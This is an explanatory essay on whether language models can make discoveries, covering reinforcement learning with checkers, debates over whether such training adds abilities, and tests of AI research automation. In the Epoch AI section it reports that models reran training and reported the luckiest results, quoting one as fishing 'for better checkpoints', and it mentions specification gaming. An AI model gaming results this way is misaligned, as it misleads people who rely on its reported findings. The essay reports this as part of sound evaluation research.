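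Gowers also points out that "counterexample" is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. The negation of this theorem is that for every N, some odd number above N is not such a sum. Vinogradov showed that this fails for some N, so formally he found a counterexample. But nobody would describe his theorem that way, because the difficulty was in proving something about all large odd numbers. A useful definition therefore has to identify the hard part of a statement, and Gowers sees no simple rule for doing that.

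By the end of the year, the numbers no longer supported the idea. Only 78 of the 372 October results (21 percent) were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Gowers had reasoned in August that if LLMs were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would lead to far more results than had appeared so far. Such an increase came two months later, but the model still made no reported progress on nine-tenths of the problems it tried.

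### Learning from a checker

Arguments about whether models interpolate often treat the training data as a fixed collection of text that people wrote. Since about 2024, developers have also trained models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem and the program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. In a common version, training then changes the probability of each attempt in proportion to

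advantage = reward − average reward of all attempts at that problem

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

At any point in training, the model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves, but that range can grow. Suppose that a model gets each step of a proof right half the time. It then completes a ten-step proof in about one attempt in 1,000, which is often enough to learn from, but a 30-step proof in only about one in a billion. If training on short proofs raises its success at each step to 80 percent, it will complete a 30-step proof about once in 800 attempts and can start learning from those too. This works only if what the model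 learns on short proofs carries over to long ones, which is not guaranteed. The small transformers that Zhao and colleagues trained on four-letter strings did not generalize to longer strings at all.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems for which a program can verify any proposed solution without a known answer to compare it with. One is to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a square grid of plus and minus ones with 668 rows, any two of which agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments, but it can't try every possible grid, because the number of grids has more than 100,000 digits.

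A checker is just as useful after training. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of being right, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one right solution, and 5,000 have a more than 99 percent chance. Without a checker, a person would have to search by hand through about 999 wrong solutions for every right one.

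Training and search of this kind create solutions that no web crawl contained, and developers can train the next model on them. The model produced this data itself, starting from problems it could barely solve, so the coverage of the training data is partly a result of the model's ability to generalize. Coverage therefore can't fully explain that ability, even if one counts the new solutions as training data and says the model is still interpolating.

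Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, makes this distinction central to his case against purely generative AI. As The Decoder reports, he thinks a system makes discoveries by producing varied candidates, evaluating each one and keeping those that succeed. Generative models produce varied candidates, but one that has only learned to imitate text has no way to evaluate them. Sutton thinks such a model can be very useful but cannot do science.

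The argument does not apply directly to a model trained against a checker. The Context (2026), a commentary on Sutton's views, accepts that a model without an outside judge can only sample from its training distribution. It adds that nearly all supposed examples of innovation by LLMs had a person, a compiler or a search program in the loop. But it says Sutton goes too far in concluding that supervised generative AI cannot discover anything.

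An outside judge is harder to identify for the October results. OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The proof about the zeta function was an exception. The agent may have checked its own steps as it reasoned, an ability that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this, because OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

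### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The Context also includes the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model could already do. The best-known evidence for this view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025), which compared models before and after such training and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when given many.

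An illustrative case with two problems shows how this can happen:

| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Expected share solved, 1 attempt | Expected share solved, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Training has made one solution much more likely and eliminated another. If this is typical, the trained model is more reliable but can solve fewer problems.

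Two replies appeared the same year. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained models still outperformed the base models at every number of attempts. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed to solve however many attempts it was given.

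For long proofs, the distinction between sharpening existing abilities and adding new ones matters less than it seems. A model with a 50 percent chance of getting each step of a 50-step proof right completes the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. At a million attempts per second, that would take about 36 years on average. If training raises its success at each step to 95 percent, it completes the proof in 8 percent of attempts. The proof was within the original model's distribution only in the sense that its probability wasn't zero, which is true of any sequence of words. It is more useful to ask whether anyone could find the proof in practice, and by that standard the training added an ability.

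### New concepts

Proving a theorem starts from definitions and axioms that someone else has chosen. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that LLMs cannot choose them. He takes the term "jump" from a letter in which Albert Einstein described how a scientist leaps from experience to axioms and then deduces their consequences. Zahavy accepts that an LLM could plausibly do the deduction. Given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915, it might derive general relativity and even find the mistake that delayed Einstein and Marcel Grossmann by two years.

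Zahavy's main evidence is that Einstein had almost no data to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, as Newton's theory requires. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. If it accounted for Mercury's drift, it might have done so by adding a planet rather than by proposing that space is curved.

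However, Einstein had another signal, which was that Newton's gravity acts instantly at a distance and so conflicts with the theory of electromagnetic fields. Zahavy concedes that an AI searching for contradictions could find this conflict, but maintains that finding a conflict is different from choosing axioms that resolve it. He argues this from a single historical case and does not test a model.

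His definition of the jump also covers more than he intends. He calls it abduction and defines it as inferring a case from a rule and a result, where deduction infers a result from a rule and a case. A mathematician who needs a code with certain properties has the rules and the desired result and must invent the case, as the model did for the Unique Games proof. His claim therefore has to rest on the narrower point that new axioms and concepts are harder to check than proofs. No program can confirm that a definition is worth having, whereas a Lean program can confirm that a code has the required properties.

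In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) gives an example of how much can depend on definitions. He describes his second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove". The proof takes a few pages once the preliminaries are right, but preparing them exhausted him so much that he never submitted the paper. A count of solved problems would include the short proof but leave out the work on the preliminaries.

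### Research with slow or uncertain checks

Machine learning research is a middle case, because experiments can show whether a method works, but they are slow and noisy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper. That paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

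Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of it on a generous reading, but slowed training considerably. At equal training time, the part of the method that the rules allowed achieved 15 percent, and that part seems to have come from techniques the model had already learned. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckier results. In its reasoning, Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 identical runs will on average score almost two points above the true value, so a useless method looks like an improvement. By contrast, repeated attempts cannot make a false proof pass Lean.

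Coverage does not explain these failures well. By the time Epoch AI finished its report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they also fell short. GPT-6 Astra built its method from a partial reconstruction of SDPO and got the highest score of all, but it didn't match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

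One of the same models did much better on a task where results can be checked quickly. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image network to 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the shortest time. The previous record was 1.98 seconds on one GPU, so a model could try a change and learn the result almost at once. Claude Fable 5 set a new record, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the old one. Quick checking may not fully explain the better result, because this task, unlike Epoch AI's, starts from an excellent solution and requires only refinements.

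Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without an automatic check. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the agents received the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections. The agents misjudged what would be worth publishing, failed to abandon unpromising directions, and responded unimaginatively to flaws in their research designs. These are failures of evaluation in Sutton's sense. The evidence is limited, however, because there were only two cases and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way.

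### Discoveries and facts seen once

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (November 2026), Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues try to explain the capacity for discovery with a theory based on a simple count in the training data. They start from the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. They call a fact that occurs once a monofact. Kalai and Vempala had shown that a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, must make false statements at a rate close to the monofact rate or higher. Such a model has to reserve some probability for facts it has not seen, and if those facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, nearly all its guesses about them will be wrong.

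Scientific facts are less arbitrary, so some unseen statements are more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume a frontier of candidates whose probability of being true, given the training data, lies between α and β. For a model's guesses on this frontier, they prove that

α / (1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries / expected false statements ≤ β / (1 − β)

A model makes, on average, one false statement per discovery if each candidate has a 50 percent chance of being true, and nine if the chance is 10 percent. Models that make discoveries must therefore also hallucinate, and a checker is valuable because it can discard the false statements.

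They also derive upper and lower limits on the probability that a model's output is a discovery. Leaving out small sampling terms, these are

upper limit = β × (monofact rate + calibration error)

lower limit = α × (1 − ρ) × (monofact rate − calibration error)

Here ρ is the share of the model's guesses about unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. With a monofact rate of 0.2, a calibration error of 0.05, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the limits are 12.5 percent and 0.75 percent. This range is wide, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate, so the experiments matter more than the formulas.

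They fine-tuned two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on materials from the November 2024 version of a public database, then asked them to name materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Each question gave the chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure, and only the exact formula counted as a discovery. A monofact here was a set of elements that occurred once in training. The researchers built training sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0 to 100 percent. In a second task, they asked the models for a single change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a given level of activity in three cell types.

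In both tasks, the models made more discoveries as the monofact rate rose. This trend held whether they had one attempt or 16, and it persisted when more reasoning raised the number of discoveries. On withheld materials from the 2024 database, false answers increased along with discoveries. The trend disappeared when the researchers repeated the training data three or five times. Repetition helped the models with few monofacts but worsened calibration for those with many.

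A higher monofact rate usually means a more varied training set, which could explain the result by itself. To rule this out, Uzunoglu and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 sets of elements each time and changed only how they distributed the examples among those sets. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate. But raising the rate this way also gives some sets more examples. At a monofact rate of 0, every set has two examples. At 40 percent, 4,000 sets have one and the other 1,000 have six. A model that trains on six materials made of the same elements may learn more about how formulas vary, so the gain need not come from the monofacts.

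The Good–Turing estimate also assumes a random sample, but the researchers chose their training sets to have particular monofact rates. The experiments therefore support a practical rule about choosing data more strongly than they support the theory behind it. The discoveries are modest compared with a new proof, because the question already supplies the elements and the structure.

Variety in training data from one science did not by itself help with another. Models trained only on DNA found far fewer materials, and the monofact rate of the DNA data made no difference. When the training set also included materials, more monofacts in the DNA data generally led to more discoveries of materials, though not at every step.
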